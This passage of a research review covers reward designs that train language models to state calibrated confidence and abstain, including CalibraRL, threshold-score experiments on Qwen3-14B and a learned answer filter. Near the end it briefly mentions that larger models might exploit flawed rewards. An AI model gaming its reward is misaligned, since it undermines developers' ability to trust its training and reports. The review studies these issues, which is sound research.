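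CalibraRL combines the two kinds of reward. It subtracts half the Brier loss from TruthRL's reward for an answer, using the average probability of the generated tokens as the confidence. It also varies the reward for abstaining between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on how often the other responses to the same question were right. The reward for abstaining is about 0.44 if one of six sampled answers is right, and about −0.44 if five of six are. If a response's token confidence equals its chance of being right, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when that chance is above roughly 30% on questions the model usually gets right, and above roughly 79% on questions it usually gets wrong.

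It is unclear how much CalibraRL's additions to TruthRL's reward help. On Llama, CalibraRL made fewer errors than TruthRL but also gave fewer correct answers, so the two scored the same. On Qwen, CalibraRL scored 20.8 and TruthRL scored 15.4. CalibraRL still scored 20.2 without the Brier term and 20.3 without the variable abstention reward. Removing both gives TruthRL's reward. Since either addition alone produced almost the whole improvement, the two may be interchangeable, or part of the gap may be chance variation between training runs.

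Zhang and colleagues also report that CalibraRL reduced ECE by 31% on average, measured only on the questions the models answered. On one dataset, the accuracy of Llama's answers rose from 43% to 69%, and their ECE fell from 0.318 to 0.193. Withholding wrong answers can by itself narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the lower ECE is not clear evidence of better confidence estimates.

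### Why the threshold is hard to learn

A fixed penalty can teach a model one threshold. Terven and colleagues provide the best evidence on training a model to adjust to whatever threshold the prompt states. They compared this training with a separate answer filter. They trained Qwen3-14B in four ways, three times each, on 504 trivia questions with stated thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, then tested it at 65% and 85%, two thresholds it hadn't seen.

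In one version, every question appeared with each of the three thresholds, and the reward used the threshold stated in the prompt. A control version used the same prompts, but its reward always used a threshold of 75%. The table gives average scores, where a correct answer at threshold t earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.

| Method | TriviaQA score | Questions answered | Wrong among answered | NQ-Open score |
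|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Trained, reward fixed at 75% | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 |
| Trained, reward follows the prompt | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Original model's rescaled confidence, with a cutoff | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Learned filter | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

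Training clearly made the model more careful, but it didn't teach the model to use the stated threshold. Raising that threshold from 65% to 85% lowered the share of questions answered by 2.0 percentage points when the reward followed the prompt and by 2.2 points when it didn't. Results also varied a lot between runs. The version whose reward followed the prompt beat the control by 0.051 and 0.075 in two of the three pairs of runs and lost by 0.019 in the other.

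Terven and colleagues point out a flaw in the training signal, which is that the threshold cancels out when none of the responses in a group abstains. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and is right three times. At t = 0.6, a right answer scores 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6, for a group average of −0.225. At t = 0.9, they score 0.1 and −0.9, for an average of −0.525. In both cases a right answer is 0.625 above the average and a wrong one is 0.375 below it, so the model learns exactly what it would have learned from correctness alone.

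If all eight responses are abstentions, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The threshold therefore affects training only when a group contains both answers and abstentions, so it can't move a model away from always answering or always abstaining. This may also help explain why the first attempt by Wu, Liu and colleagues failed, since they also used GRPO. GRPO usually divides rewards by their spread within the group, which removes the threshold's effect from an all-answer group even with the full penalty of t/(1−t).

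When the score includes stated confidence, the algorithm can learn from any question on which the responses' confidence figures vary. If all eight answers are wrong but their figures range from 30% to 95%, the response that stated 30% still gets the highest joint score.

The learned filter did best in the table, and its training is closer to strictly proper scoring than to threshold scoring. Terven and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model with the log score to judge whether an answer is correct, then rescaled its probabilities and applied the threshold with a program. On TriviaQA, the filter's AUROC was 0.852, compared with 0.779 for the original model's judgments. At t = 0.85, the original model's confidence let through answers to only 2 of 2,000 questions, while the filter let through answers to about 21% of the questions, and 89% of those answers were right.

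The filter learned from 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 questions, while each reinforcement learning run used 504 questions. But training the filter took about 40 minutes per run, compared with two hours for reinforcement learning. On NQ-Open, every method scored worse than always abstaining.

Threshold rewards can still be useful. In an earlier round of experiments, Terven and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B trained on the threshold score with the same model trained on correctness, at thresholds of 60% and 80%. On TriviaQA, the threshold-trained model scored 0.034 and the correctness-trained model scored −0.133. Threshold training was much better than correctness training, but it did not clearly beat a simple cutoff on the original model's rescaled confidence.

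### How far the results carry over to frontier models

The largest model any of these researchers trained has 14 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, and their developers train them on many more kinds of tasks. ByteDance Seed, which develops its own large models, did much of the work with Wu, Liu and colleagues, but on a small open model rather than a commercial one.

In Wu, Liu and colleagues' comparison on BeyondAIME, GPT-5 and o4-mini were the only frontier models whose accuracy clearly rose with their stated confidence. OpenAI might have rewarded confidence or abstention during training, but the difference might have another cause, and test results can't show which reward a laboratory used.

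The harm from rewarding only correctness is the result most likely to hold at larger scale. It follows from the incentive, and it appeared in models from several families, which became overconfident in some experiments and stopped abstaining in others. How much a better reward helps is less certain. Qwen3-8B gained less on HotpotQA than the older Qwen2.5-7B did, and GPT-5 already had a calibration error of 0.160 on BeyondAIME without any of this training. A larger model might also find exploits that a small one misses. Damani and colleagues suspect that whether a model exploits a flawed reward depends on its size as well as on the data.

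Following a stated threshold could become easier with scale. Models that already abstain more at higher thresholds would produce groups with both answers and abstentions, which the training signal depends on. The poor results from 4- and 14-billion-parameter models are therefore weak evidence of how the same reward would affect a frontier model.

The restriction to checkable answers is harder to get around. Both kinds of reward need a grader to decide whether each response is right, and the experiments used integers, short names and multiple-choice letters. For a legal opinion or a business plan, a developer would have to rely on another model's judgment, which would include grading errors. Alternatively, the developer could train on checkable questions and hope that the skill transfers. So far it has transferred only partly. Models trained on one subject get better at ranking their answers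 in other subjects but remain badly calibrated in them.

A laboratory could settle much of this by training two copies of the same large model, one under each reward, and then testing both on subjects that were not in the training data. Both runs would use the same algorithm and the same weights on the thresholds.
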